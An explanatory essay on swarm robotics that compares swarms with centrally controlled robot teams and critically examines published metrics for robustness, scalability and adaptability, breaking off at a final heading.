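# Are swarms more robust, scalable and adaptable than centrally controlled robot teams, and how can this be measured?

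## What is a swarm, and why is it expected to be more robust, scalable and adaptable?

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate using only what each robot senses nearby and the messages it exchanges with its neighbours. No robot or computer directs the group or has information about all of it. The alternative is centralised control, in which one unit gathers information about the whole group and tells each robot what to do. The field of swarm robotics took its idea from ants, termites and bees. Its first few studies date from the 1990s, and most of its growth came after 2000.

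Many roboticists expect a swarm to be more robust, scalable and adaptable than a centrally controlled team. Robustness is how well a group maintains its performance when robots fail or their sensors and motors are noisy. Scalability is how performance changes as robots join the group, and adaptability is how well the group maintains its performance when the environment or task changes.

### One warehouse, several ways to run it

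*Swarm Performance Indicators* (Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert, 2023) simulates a robot swarm in a warehouse. Users request particular items, which the robots find in a 10 m by 10 m space and carry to a delivery area. The score is the number of correct deliveries in 500 seconds. The robots have no map. Each one wanders at random, avoids collisions and reads the ID of any item within range.

Robots carrying a requested item gradually make their way back to the delivery area without any record of where it is. Each robot in the delivery area broadcasts a timer set to zero. Once the robot leaves, the timer counts up in seconds and goes blank after ten. A robot carrying the item heads for the neighbour with the lowest timer, because that neighbour was in the delivery area most recently.

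A centralised version of the same warehouse would have a coordinator, a computer that receives the position of every robot and item, chooses a robot for each request and sends it a route. If the coordinator crashes, deliveries stop, so it is a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system. Varadharajan (2022) calls centralisation the best-established approach in industrial robotics and warns that one fault or lost connection at the central computer can cause drones to fall onto passers-by.

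Hybrid control mixes the two. The computer might assign the requests and let the robots steer themselves, or the robots might form a hierarchy among themselves and replace the leader if it fails.

| Warehouse | Who talks to whom | Who has global information |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm | Each robot with the neighbours in range | Nobody |
| Hybrid, self-formed hierarchy | Robots with a temporary leader | The leader, while it leads |
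| Hybrid, central assignment and local steering | Robots with the computer, and with each other at close range | The computer |
| Centralised | Every robot with the computer | The computer |

The rows are points on a scale, and real systems fall between them. A system can also match different rows in the two columns. For example, robots that all read the same live map but make their own decisions have global information and no coordinator. In *Swarm Robotics*, an early attempt to define the field, Şahin (2005) meant his criteria to measure how far the word "swarm" applies to a system, and warned against using them as a checklist. One criterion is that sensing and communication should be local, though he allowed a global channel for loading a common program onto all the robots, provided they don't coordinate through it. The simulated warehouse is fairly close to the limit of what he allowed,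 since every robot needs the current request, which comes from outside the group.

### Why no leader should mean no collapse

The warehouse swarm is expected to be robust for two reasons. Its robots are interchangeable, so any of them can fetch any item, and it has no leader whose loss would stop the rest. When a robot fails, the swarm should lose only that robot's deliveries.

Şahin gave a longer list of reasons for robustness, drawn from social insects: redundancy (another individual can make up for a lost one), decentralised coordination, the simplicity of each robot, which leaves less to go wrong, and the large number of sensors, which together detect a signal in noise better than one can. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini made the boldest argument in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*. They argued that a swarm has no command hierarchy and so no common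 point of failure, and that its fault tolerance "comes for free", whereas designers of conventional distributed systems must work hard to achieve it.

All of this assumes that a failed robot does no harm. That is roughly true of a robot with a flat battery, which becomes an obstacle for the others to drive around. It can be badly wrong when a robot fails only partially and still influences its neighbours. Suppose a warehouse robot's timer sticks at two seconds while the robot wanders along the far wall. Loaded robots that come within range will follow it, because their rules treat a low timer value as a sign that a robot has just come from the delivery area.

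Winfield and his co-authors saw a version of this in the same paper that called fault tolerance free. Their swarm had to move together towards a target, and a robot whose motors had failed but whose radio still worked "anchored" the others. Robots that failed completely disrupted the group least. Later trials with real robots measured how much anchoring hinders a swarm.

A second problem is that redundancy and decentralisation are separate design choices, so the benefits of one can be mistaken for the benefits of the other. A centrally controlled warehouse can run twelve robots when it needs only ten, and keep a standby computer with a live copy of the data. It can then survive the loss of two robots and a crash of the main computer, though a fault in something both computers share, such as the radio network or the software, can still stop it. A swarm can also lack redundancy. If a job needs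 ten robots and the swarm has only ten, it has no replacement when one breaks, even though it doesn't depend on a leader.

The literature often conflates redundancy with decentralised control. IRIDIA, the artificial-intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, attributes a swarm's fault tolerance to "high redundancy" and explains this by the absence of a central controller, leaders and robots with predefined roles. But any robot team can have redundancy. The laboratory's summary of *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* lists it among the essential benefits of multi-robot systems in general, and adds that few studies had examined the robustness it was claimed to provide.

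Spare capacity alone may explain why a swarm of twenty robots keeps working after losing two. In *The Cooperation of Swarm-Bots*, Mondada, Gambardella and colleagues (2005) wrote that centralised control made two modular robot systems less robust to failures than a decentralised approach. Supporting that claim would require comparing a swarm with a centrally controlled team that has the same number of spares, including a spare coordinator.

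### Why neighbours matter more than numbers

For scalability the argument runs through locality:

1. Each robot interacts only with the robots within its sensing and communication range.
2. The number of robots in range is about the same whether the group has ten members or a thousand.
3. The work each robot does to coordinate therefore stays the same as the group grows.
4. So the group can grow without a redesign.

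A coordinator has no such protection. It has to handle a report from every robot, and if it checks each pair of robots for a possible collision, it has 45 pairs to check with ten robots and 4,950 with a hundred. (Whether that strains a modern computer is another matter.)

The second step holds only if density, the number of robots per unit of space, stays roughly constant. IRIDIA states this condition, but many shorter versions of the argument leave it out. If N robots spread evenly over an area A and each can sense to a distance r, then, ignoring the walls, a robot has on average (N − 1)πr²/A neighbours. In the hundred-square-metre warehouse, with a sensing range of one metre, ten robots would have about 0.3 neighbours each and a hundred would have about three. Keeping the figure at 0.3 for a hundred robots would take a warehouse of roughly a thousand square metres. In practice, the floor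 area usually stays the same when robots are added, so density rises.

Winfield et al. partly answer this. In their algorithm, each robot broadcasts only its own ID and those of its immediate neighbours, and the message travels a single hop. Because robots take up space, only a limited number fit within range of one another, and this maximum is the same in a swarm of 100 as in one of 10,000. This caps the messages each robot has to handle at any density, but it doesn't cap interference, the time or performance that robots lose by getting in each other's way. Robots with the maximum number of neighbours are packed so tightly that they hardly move, even though their radios can still handle the messages. Locality therefore limits the work of coordination, but the four steps above don't show whether the hundredth robot delivers any items.

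Keeping the density of robots constant would not answer that question either. In a warehouse with ten times the floor area but still one delivery point, the average trip is about three times as long (the square root of ten), so each robot delivers less even without traffic jams.

### Why reacting should beat planning

Swarms are expected to be adaptable because robots that respond to what they currently sense will change their behaviour when their surroundings change, without reporting to a coordinator and waiting for a reply. If someone moves the delivery area to the opposite wall, nobody has to redraw a map or issue a new plan. The robots' old timers go blank within ten seconds, the first robot to wander into the new area starts broadcasting zero, and loaded robots begin to follow the new trail.

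IRIDIA calls this property flexibility. It adds that the robots in a swarm allocate themselves to tasks as conditions require and need no infrastructure laid down in advance. Şahin also calls it flexibility and gives ants as an example. Ants in the same colony search for food individually, drag large prey as a group and link their bodies into chains to pull leaves together, and they coordinate differently for each task.

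Sometimes, though, robots can't sense enough locally to pick the right response. If a run of orders comes in for items in one corner while most of the robots are in another, no robot can sense that the group is badly placed. A coordinator with a map would have that information immediately. Varadharajan, who favours decentralised methods because of the falling drones, concedes that these methods can leave individual robots without knowledge of the overall situation. Winfield and his co-authors report that robots gathering scattered objects into a cluster often cannot detect that the job is finished. If left running, they may break up the cluster and build another somewhere else.

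The delivery-area example also favours the swarm more than it seems to. A central system can give every robot the new location by correcting one map, while the robots in a swarm have to find it by chance. Which is quicker depends on how often the area moves and how soon the coordinator finds out.

### Parallel work and team work

How far these arguments apply depends on the kind of job. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, distinguish parallel work from team work. Any single robot could complete parallel work alone, and more robots finish it faster. In team work, the desired behaviour appears only when several robots interact.

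Their own swarm is a very pure example of team work. Small wheeled robots move as a group towards an infrared beacon, although each robot can sense only whether the beacon is visible, not its direction. Robots lit by the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others do, and this difference moves the whole group towards the beacon. In the experiments, the effect required at least five robots.

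How much redundancy protects a group depends on how many working robots the job needs. Suppose each of ten robots has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a job, independently of the rest. If one working robot is enough, the job fails only when all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the job needs five, the probability of failure rises to about one in 7,000. If it needs nine, the group fails about a quarter of the time. The robots are the same in all three cases and have no leader; only the number of working robots needed differs. Having many robots therefore makes a group robust when they work in parallel and broken ones stay out of the way, but this benefit shrinks as the number the task needs approaches the number in the group.

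Fetching items is mostly parallel work, but a lone robot in Milner's warehouse would have no neighbour's timer to follow, so under those rules it would presumably reach the delivery area only by luck. Many practical tasks probably also combine parallel work with some reliance on other robots.

### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

Stated carefully, the claim is a design goal. Şahin lists robustness, flexibility and scalability as desirable properties that motivate the field. Brambilla, Ferrante and colleagues (2013), in the review *Swarm robotics*, write that the field "aims at designing" collective behaviours that have them. IRIDIA goes a little further, saying that the principles behind swarms "promote the realization" of such systems. A reviewer of its article proposed "may lead to" instead, but the authors rejected the phrase because they thought it was too weak and made the benefits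 sound accidental. The same article lists the lack of well-defined metrics among the field's open problems.

The stronger claim is that a swarm has these properties because it is a swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield reported that research papers frequently assert this, and replied that it is "not safe to assume". They accept that swarms may tolerate the failure of individual robots unusually well, but object to the claim that swarms have such properties "automatically". They point out that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that general. Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016), including Bjerknes and Winfield, still found that claims of robustness often lacked empirical or theoretical analysis. Milner and her co-authors made the same complaint in 2023.

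Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2020), in *Reflections on the future of swarm robotics*, say that one of the main lessons of the field's first two decades is that fault tolerance and scalability do not come automatically and "require a careful design". They think it is even harder to make a swarm that works in conditions its designers did not foresee (their meaning of "robustness") or that adapts its behaviour to new ones. In a follow-up, *Swarm Robotics* (2021), they observed that only a few published experiments had used numbers of robots comparable to a biological swarm, so the case for robot swarms relies heavily on the analogy with ants.

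The people who built swarms and the people who questioned the claims about them are partly the same, and the builders became more careful about what they claimed. Dorigo, who works at IRIDIA, co-wrote the 2013 review, and Winfield co-wrote both the "comes for free" claim and the paper that attacked that assumption. Milner and her co-authors would now ask anyone who calls a swarm robust to name the failure mode (the particular way a robot fails) and to say how many robots can fail that way before the swarm is no longer robust.

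## How have robustness, scalability and adaptability been turned into numbers?

Every attempt to measure these properties starts with a performance score P, such as the number of items delivered in 500 seconds. The researcher changes one thing (the number of robots, their condition or their surroundings) and records how P changes. Researchers disagree about which property each change tests and how far P can fall before a group fails.

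### The same words for different tests

Şahin defines robustness as a swarm's ability to keep operating, even if more slowly, when individual robots fail or the environment is disturbed. According to Milner and colleagues, Dorigo and colleagues also include the environment. In *Improved Swarm Engineering*, Harwell and Gini (2020) define robustness as a response to "internal, as opposed to environmental, stimuli", meaning noisy sensors and motors, robots that fail and robots that join. Milner and colleagues count only failed robots.

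| Event | Şahin | Harwell and Gini | Milner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot's motors fail | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness, fault tolerance |
| Wind slows all the robots | Robustness | Flexibility | Adaptability |
| Robots join partway through | Scalability | Robustness | Scalability |
| The swarm gets a different kind of task | Flexibility | No metric | No metric |

Definitions of scalability also conflict. Kuckling (2023) writes that adding or removing robots does not significantly affect the performance of a scalable swarm. Hamann and Reina, whom Milner and colleagues quote, require performance to rise with group size. A swarm that delivers twice as much after doubling in size is ideal by Hamann and Reina's definition but fails a literal reading of Kuckling's. Kuckling probably means that added robots shouldn't disrupt the others. That would be close to the definition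 from Şahin, who asks only that changes in group size leave the coordination mechanisms "relatively undisturbed".

Harwell and Gini changed their definition of adaptability between 2019 and 2020. *Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles* (2019) says that an adaptable swarm should limit its losses in bad conditions and exploit good ones. Under the definition in the 2020 paper, its performance should stay the same in all conditions, which means resisting gains as well as losses.

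### Early metrics from ant-like robots

Hecker and Moses (2015), in *Beyond pheromones*, proposed a set of metrics for robots that search a floor for tags, as ants search for seeds. A genetic algorithm, which breeds better settings over many simulated generations, tuned the robots' search behaviour. The score was the number of tags collected in an hour. (The robots shared their trail markers through a central server, so strictly speaking this was a hybrid system.)

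Each metric compares two scores, E₁ and E₂:

- **Scalability** is E₂/E₁, where E₁ is the score of a lone robot and E₂ is the score per robot in a larger group. Six physical robots had a scalability of 56%, so together they collected about 3.4 times as much as one robot.
- **Flexibility** is also E₂/E₁. It compares a strategy evolved for a different arrangement of tags with one evolved for the arrangement in the test. In simulation, a strategy evolved on a mixture of large piles, small piles and single tags scored 82% when all the tags lay in four big clusters and 86% when they lay at random.
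- **Error tolerance** is (E₂ − E₁)/E₁. Both strategies face realistic sensor errors, but the algorithm evolved only the second one with those errors present. On clustered tags the result was 14%.

The name "error tolerance" is misleading because the 14% measures how much the design process gained by taking sensor errors into account in advance. A swarm could have a high error tolerance in this sense and still lose most of its performance to errors. Sensor errors cut the simulated swarms' average score on clustered tags from 190 to 110, a loss of 42%.

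Measuring flexibility and error tolerance also requires designing two strategies, so these measures suit people developing a swarm better than people thinking of buying one. Milner and colleagues' metrics require only the finished system and apply equally well to a team with a coordinator.

### Scalability between two group sizes

Milner and colleagues use percentage changes throughout. A loss of ten deliveries is hard to interpret without knowing how many the group made before and how large a disturbance caused the loss. %ΔP is the change in performance divided by the original performance, written as a fraction, so −0.10 is a loss of 10%. N is the original number of robots, and m is the number that join or fail.

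Scalability is the percentage change in performance divided by the percentage change in group size:

S = %ΔP / (m/N)

If S is positive, the larger group delivers more in total. If S is above 1, performance has grown by a larger percentage than the group, so the average robot delivers more than before. Milner and colleagues call this superlinear. They keep the warehouse the same size for every group size, so any crowding lowers the swarm's score.

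Here are their simulated scores, with the deliveries per robot and the value of S for each step:

| Robots | Deliveries in 500 s | Per robot | S from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 1.80 | |
| 10 | 18 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 29 | 1.45 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 33 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 45 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 56 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 65 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 74 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 150 | 69 | 0.46 | −0.14 |

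From 30 to 40 robots, deliveries rise by 36% and the group grows by 33%, so S is 1.09. Milner and colleagues conclude that adding ten robots to a group of 30 can be expected to give a superlinear gain. But from 20 to 40 robots, deliveries rise by only 55% while the group doubles, so S is 0.55. The gain from 30 to 40 seems superlinear only because deliveries at 30 are low, which also explains why the step from 20 to 30 looks so poor.

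That low score may be due to chance. In their tests of robot failure, Milner and colleagues report that 25 healthy robots made 39 deliveries, six more than 30 robots made. If the set-up was the same, adding five robots to 25 would give an S of −0.77, and adding another ten would then be superlinear. Random variation between runs is a much more likely explanation.

Milner and colleagues do not state how many runs they made or give error bars. The robots wander at random, so results will vary between runs. As a rough guide, if deliveries were independent random events, a swarm that averages 39 deliveries would typically make about six more or fewer in a single run (the square root of 39), which is as large as the gap between 33 and 39. Fitting a scaling law to all nine group sizes would make the result less dependent on any one of them.

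### Robustness and fault tolerance

Milner and colleagues measure the effect of failures in two ways. Robustness compares the performance lost with the share of robots that have failed:

R = %ΔP + m/N

If a tenth of the robots fail and deliveries fall by less than a tenth, R is positive and the swarm counts as robust. The limit on losses is the share of deliveries that the failed robots would have made themselves. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had defined how much loss is acceptable, and suggest this limit as a reasonable one.

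Fault tolerance asks whether the group would be better off without its broken robots:

FT = %ΔP with m faulty robots present − %ΔP with those m robots removed

A positive FT means that the faulty robots still help on balance, perhaps because a robot with broken wheels continues to pass on messages. Measuring FT requires an extra experiment with a smaller, healthy swarm.

The simulated swarm had 25 robots and made 39 deliveries when all of them worked. Milner and colleagues then made one, two or three robots fail in each of four ways:

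| Robots affected | Removed | Always signal "in delivery area" | Cannot pick up items | Cannot communicate | Cannot deliver items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 12 |

Robots that can't deliver cause by far the worst result. With two of them in the swarm, deliveries drop from 39 to 15, a 62% loss when 8% of the robots have failed, so R is −0.54. With the same two robots removed, the swarm makes 35 deliveries, so FT is (15 − 35)/39, or −0.51. Most of the loss therefore comes from keeping the broken robots in the swarm. The swarm has to fill requests in order, so a robot that picks up the requested item and can't hand it over blocks every later request.

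A single robot with this fault did no harm. Perhaps it never held a requested item for long, since the robots also put items down at random. If so, another run could have gone very differently.

The swarm made 41 deliveries with one robot that always signals that it is in the delivery area and 35 with three such robots, hardly different from removing them. This fault, like the wandering robot's stuck timer, might be expected to be dangerous. Guessing which faults matter is clearly difficult, so Milner and colleagues have good reason to insist on a separate test for each failure mode.

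Several of the faults appear to improve the swarm, but chance is the simplest explanation. Some of the improvements could be real, since a robot that can't pick anything up still passes on its timer. But the score also rose to 41 with two robots that can't communicate, which pass on nothing, and 22 healthy robots made more deliveries than 23. By the rough guide above, distinguishing an average of 39 from one of 41 would take about eighty runs of each. Half of the twelve fault-tolerance results depend on a difference of two deliveries or fewer. The fall to 15 and 12 deliveries is far too large to attribute to chance, although its exact size is uncertain.

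R and FT can also have opposite signs for the same experiment. When three robots can't pick up items, 12% of the swarm has failed but deliveries fall by only 10%, so R is slightly positive (0.02). The swarm would have made one more delivery without those robots, so FT is slightly negative (−0.03). A difference this small could be noise, but more runs would not eliminate such conflicts, because R compares the loss in deliveries with the share of robots that failed. In a group with diminishing returns, the last few robots contribute less than an average share, so losing them reduces deliveries by less than that share.

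The algebra for robots that simply vanish is short. Let s be the fraction of their proportional share that the group loses with them. Then %ΔP is −s × m/N, and

R = (m/N) × (1 − s)

If each robot contributes fully, s is 1 and R is zero. If the surplus robots contribute nothing, s is zero and R rises to m/N. Removing 50 robots from the 150-robot swarm raises deliveries from 69 to 74 and gives an R of 0.41. This score is excellent because the swarm was overcrowded to begin with, so poor scalability and high robustness can both reflect the same overcrowding.

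R also has a lower limit that rises as more robots fail. P can't fall below zero, so %ΔP can't fall below −1, and the lowest possible R is m/N − 1. If all the robots fail and deliveries stop, R is zero, which is a better score than the −0.54 of a swarm that still makes 15 deliveries. Values of R are therefore comparable only when the same share of robots has failed.

Other researchers still devise their own tests. In *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024), a group of microrobots rotating a rod kept 30% of its performance when half of its actions were random. The researchers describe the group as still functional, which would fit Şahin's definition. If we count random actions as failed robots, however, R is −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, and the group is not robust by this measure.

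*Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a task-specific score: the error in the spacing and angles of a lattice formed by 100 simulated agents. In one test, some agents froze after the lattice was complete, but the score didn't change because agents in a finished lattice only need to stay still. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) illustrates the response to failures with robots' trajectories and describes its trials as "representative perturbation tests" that give no worst-case guarantee.

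### Adaptability and its hidden floor

The fourth metric of Milner and colleagues compares the change in performance with the change in some feature x of the task or environment, such as the width of the warehouse:

A = %ΔP / |%Δx| + 1

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change in x matters, not its direction. If performance improves, A is above 1. If performance falls by a smaller percentage than x has changed, A is between 0 and 1 and the swarm still counts as adaptable. If performance falls by a larger percentage, A is negative and the swarm does not count as adaptable.

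Milner and colleagues tested 25 robots with different warehouse widths, delivery-area widths and numbers of stored items. The warehouse widths are much smaller than the 10 m arena they describe elsewhere, so these tests presumably used a different layout. The last column shows the lowest possible value of A, which a swarm would score if it stopped delivering.

| Change | Deliveries | A | Lowest possible A |
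|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse width, 0.5 to 1 m | 47 to 41 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Warehouse width, 0.5 to 1.5 m | 47 to 21 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse width, 0.5 to 2 m | 47 to 8 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Delivery-area width, 0.2 to 0.15 m | 41 to 37 | 0.61 | −3.00 |
| Delivery-area width, 0.2 to 0.1 m | 41 to 26 | 0.27 | −1.00 |
| Delivery-area width, 0.2 to 0.05 m | 41 to 16 | 0.19 | −0.33 |
| Stored items, 60 to 70 | 44 to 31 | −0.77 | −5.00 |

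The swarm counts as adaptable in the widest warehouse, where it loses 83% of its deliveries, but not when the number of items rises from 60 to 70 and it loses 30%. The 1.5 m and 2 m warehouses get the same score, although the swarm makes 21 deliveries in one and 8 in the other.

Once x has at least doubled, no swarm can fail the test, however badly it performs. Performance can't be negative, so %ΔP is never below −1, and after such an increase |%Δx| is at least 1. Dividing %ΔP by |%Δx| therefore gives at least −1, and adding 1 gives an A of at least zero. The lowest possible A keeps rising as x increases further. At four times the original width, a swarm that delivered nothing would score 0.67, only just below the real swarm's 0.72.

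The score, A, also depends on how the researcher describes the change. Narrowing the delivery area from 0.2 to 0.05 m reduces its width by 75%, which gives an A of 0.19. The same change increases the number of robots per metre of delivery area by 300%, and using that number as x gives an A of 0.80. If x starts at zero, A is undefined, because the formula divides by the starting value. Researchers therefore can't calculate A for an experiment as simple as adding obstacles to an empty floor, even though Milner and colleagues name the number of obstacles as a suitable x.

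Replacing %ΔP with ln(P_new/P_old) and %Δx with ln(x_new/x_old) would fix the first two problems, because there would be no floor, and a quantity and its reciprocal would give the same answer. The three warehouse widths would then score 0.80, 0.27 and −0.28, which follows the collapse in deliveries much better. The extra items would score −1.27, so the swarm would fail both of the tests in which it plainly did badly.

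### Comparing performance over time

Even with logarithms, A would compare separate runs in which conditions stay fixed. It measures how sensitive a swarm is to a setting, but does not show what happens when the setting changes during a run or how long the robots take to recover. Milner and colleagues recognise a similar limit in R and FT, which use only the final score and leave out the time a swarm needs to repair its behaviour.

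Harwell and Gini record performance at every time step and compare the resulting curve with an ideal one. They measure the gap by dynamic time warping, which can match two curves even when one runs late. A smaller gap is always better. If the ideal curve is 10, 10, 5, 5, 10, 10 deliveries a minute and the swarm's is 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 10, the swarm has the same dip a minute later. Subtracting the curves minute by minute gives a total difference of 10. Dynamic time warping gives zero, because it lets one point on either curve match several consecutive points on the other, keeps the points in order, and adds up the differences for the best possible match.

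With this method, Harwell and Gini define three metrics that differ only in the ideal curve:

- **Reactivity** compares the swarm with one whose performance rises and falls in exact proportion to conditions.
- **Adaptability** compares it with its own performance in ideal conditions, so the ideal is not to change at all.
- **Robustness to noise** compares it with its own performance when its sensors and motors are free of noise.

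Suppose wind slows all the robots in a swarm by 40% for an hour. The swarm is perfectly reactive if its output falls from 100 deliveries an hour to 60, and perfectly adaptable if its output stays at 100. No swarm can be both, and Harwell and Gini describe reactivity and adaptability as opposing axes that suit different design requirements. There seems to be little reason to prefer a reactive swarm while the wind blows, but reactivity is more useful when conditions improve, because a reactive swarm then speeds up.

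The adaptability metric penalises that kind of improvement. A swarm that makes 120 deliveries in unusually good conditions is as far from its ideal curve as one that makes 80 in bad conditions. Milner and colleagues would give the first swarm a score above 1. Two papers that both report "adaptability" can therefore rank the same two swarms in opposite orders.

Harwell and Gini say that reactivity is about "how quickly and proportionally" performance changes, but dynamic time warping mostly removes differences in timing from the comparison. Unless the user limits how far the method may shift the points, a swarm that responds promptly and one that responds much later can have nearly the same score. The method is still a sensible choice for noisy curves, and it allows for the fact that no real swarm can respond instantly.

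For changes in group size, Harwell and Gini use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Robots leave the swarm at one average rate, when they break down or are assigned to another job, and return at another after repair or reassignment. These rates determine the average time a robot spends at work. The metric then adds up, over all time steps, the difference between the swarm's actual performance and its ideal performance scaled down by the time lost. If robots are present for 80% of the intended time and the ideal is 100 deliveries, the swarm must make more than 80 deliveries to get a positive score. This is the same standard as R, which allows performance to fall in proportion to the number of robots lost.

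The calculation works only if robots return faster than they leave. If robots break down permanently and nobody replaces them, the formula for their average time away divides by zero. Harwell and Gini still report results for a search-and-rescue swarm that only loses robots, so they must have calculated these another way. Permanent loss is probably the case most people have in mind when they call a swarm robust.

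Their data are at least much more thorough. Each result is an average of 192 simulated runs of 10,000 seconds.

### A formula upside down

Harwell and Gini wanted a scalability metric that predicts how larger groups will perform. They objected that performance per robot, which Hecker and Moses use, describes only the group sizes already tested. They chose the Karp–Flatt metric, which computer scientists use to measure how much of a program can't be shared among processors.

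The university lecture notes *Lecture 5* derive it as follows. Suppose a job takes time T on one processor, and a fraction e of it has to run in sequence. On p processors the job takes eT + (1 − e)T/p. The speedup ψ is T divided by this time, so

1/ψ = e + (1 − e)/p

and solving for e gives

e = (1/ψ − 1/p) / (1 − 1/p)

In an example from the notes, eight processors run a program 4.71 times as fast as one, so e is 0.10, meaning that a tenth of the work ran in sequence. If e is the same for every number of processors, the program itself limits the speedup, and the speedup on a larger machine is easy to predict. If e grows with the number of processors, the overhead of coordinating them is growing too.

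This idea is promising for swarms because people want to know their coordination costs. Harwell and Gini replace the number of processors with the ratio of the two group sizes, N₂/N₁, and the speedup with the ratio of their performances, P(N₂)/P(N₁). Their scalability score C sums 1 − e over time steps, and they state that higher values are better.

Their printed formula, however, has P(N₂)/P(N₁) in the place where the original has 1/ψ. The speedup is upside down. The effect is easy to check by working out C both ways for a single time step:

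| Change in group size | Change in performance | C with 1/ψ | C as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Doubles | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| 20 to 40 robots (Milner and colleagues) | 29 to 45 | 0.71 | −1.10 |
| 100 to 150 robots (Milner and colleagues) | 74 to 69 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| Doubles | Halves | −2.00 | 1.00 |

As printed, the formula gives the ideal swarm −2 and a swarm that halves its output when it doubles in size a perfect 1. Harwell and Gini's 2019 version had the reciprocal, so this looks like a slip made while rewriting the formula. Their graphs may well come from a correct calculation. Their code is published and worth checking before relying on the scalability results.

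The formula for reactivity seems to have a sign error as well. It multiplies ideal performance by (V + I)/I, where I is the ideal conditions and V is the deviation from them, which Harwell and Gini define as positive when conditions get worse. If I is positive, the formula makes the "ideal" reactive swarm perform better in worse conditions, although they write that its performance should fall.

### Why a bad swarm can score well

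Even with correct formulas and plenty of runs, all of these metrics compare a group only with itself under other conditions. A group that always performs badly can therefore score well, because its performance has little room to drop.

Suppose a swarm of 25 robots makes one delivery in 500 seconds, and still makes one after two robots fail. The failures haven't reduced its deliveries, so its R is 0.08, the highest value possible unless failures improve performance. Its A is 1 for any change in the warehouse that leaves it at one delivery. Its distance from Harwell and Gini's ideal curve is zero, a perfect score for adaptability. The swarm with two robots that couldn't deliver made fifteen times as many deliveries, but its R was −0.54.

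The bias is stronger in Harwell and Gini's distances, because they are measured in units of performance instead of percentages. A swarm that drops from 100 deliveries an hour to 90 is 10 away from its ideal. A swarm that drops from 10 to 5 is only 5 away, so it counts as more adaptable despite losing half its output.

Hecker and Moses's measure of scalability has a similar weakness because its baseline is a single robot. In Milner and colleagues' warehouse, a single robot might deliver almost nothing, so any group would look highly scalable by comparison. Harwell and Gini avoid this problem by comparing two groups, since some methods work only above a certain group size.

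Milner and colleagues would reply that they deliberately separated these properties from performance. They intend the metrics to supplement the usual scores, and point out that a swarm whose deliveries fall from 44 to 31 may still be good enough for its owner. They also want researchers to report the full conditions with each number, describing a swarm as adaptable to a certain range of widths, for a certain task in a certain warehouse, rather than just "adaptable".

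This deals well with the problem of the bad swarm, because anyone who sees R next to a score of one delivery will not be impressed by R. It doesn't fix the problem with A when x has more than doubled. The claim that the swarm adapts to widths from 0.5 to 2 m is misleading even though it states its conditions properly. A reader would learn more from the two delivery counts, 47 and 8.

Milner and colleagues also suggest including the metrics in the fitness functions that guide the automatic design of swarms, but the reply is less help there. A genetic algorithm uses only the number that the fitness function produces. R depends on the ratio of the damaged swarm's performance to the healthy swarm's, so the algorithm can raise R by making the healthy swarm worse. Unless the function also gives enough weight to performance itself, the algorithm may well produce a swarm that delivers one item under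 all conditions.

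## Does a swarm keep working when some of its robots fail?

Whether a swarm keeps working depends mostly on how its robots fail. Swarms tend to cope well with robots that stop working completely, but much worse with robots that stop moving and keep signalling. Roboticists predicted this difference before they measured it.

### Six ways for a robot to fail

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined a wireless swarm that has to stay together, move towards a beacon and surround it. They used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method of listing every part that can fail and working out what each failure would do to the whole system.

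| What fails in one robot | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | The robot anchors the swarm whenever the swarm has to move |
| Communications | The robot wanders off and gets lost |
| Avoidance sensors | The robot may hit obstacles or the target |
| Beacon sensor | Almost none |
| Control system | The robot gets lost or, at worst, anchors the swarm |
| Everything | The robot becomes an obstacle |

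Dead motors matter so much because of the rule that keeps the swarm together. Each robot regularly broadcasts its presence. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. If too few are, it assumes it is leaving the swarm and turns round. Robots that sense the beacon turn round whenever they lose contact with any neighbour.

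If a robot's motors fail but its radio still works, it keeps broadcasting, so the others still treat it as a member of the swarm. When they move out of its range, they lose contact, turn round and come back. A robot with a flat battery broadcasts nothing, so its neighbours soon stop counting it and drive around it.

Winfield and Nembrini checked how each of the six faults affected each of five things the swarm does, for a total of 30 combinations. The effect was serious in six combinations, minor in nine and absent in fifteen. They concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust.

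The count makes the swarm look more robust than it is. All six serious combinations affect the swarm's main job, which is to move towards the beacon, get past obstacles and surround the target. The other two behaviours are staying together and maintaining a radio network, and a robot can contribute to both without moving. Winfield and Nembrini also expect the motor drive to be the robot's least reliable part, so the most harmful fault may also be the most common.

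Their own reliability formula points the same way. Let p be the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and q the chance that it fails completely. If one anchor is enough to stop the swarm, and otherwise the swarm stops only when every robot is dead, the probability that it works is

(1 − p)^N − q^N

With p at 0.001 and q at 0.1, the best group size is between three and four robots. Each extra robot is a spare but also another possible anchor, and beyond four robots the added risk of an anchor outweighs the benefit of a spare. At a thousand robots the probability falls to 0.37. Winfield and Nembrini attached "a clear health warning" to this result. The formula is certainly too pessimistic, since in some of their simulations the swarm pulled free of an anchor.

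### Ten robots and a beacon

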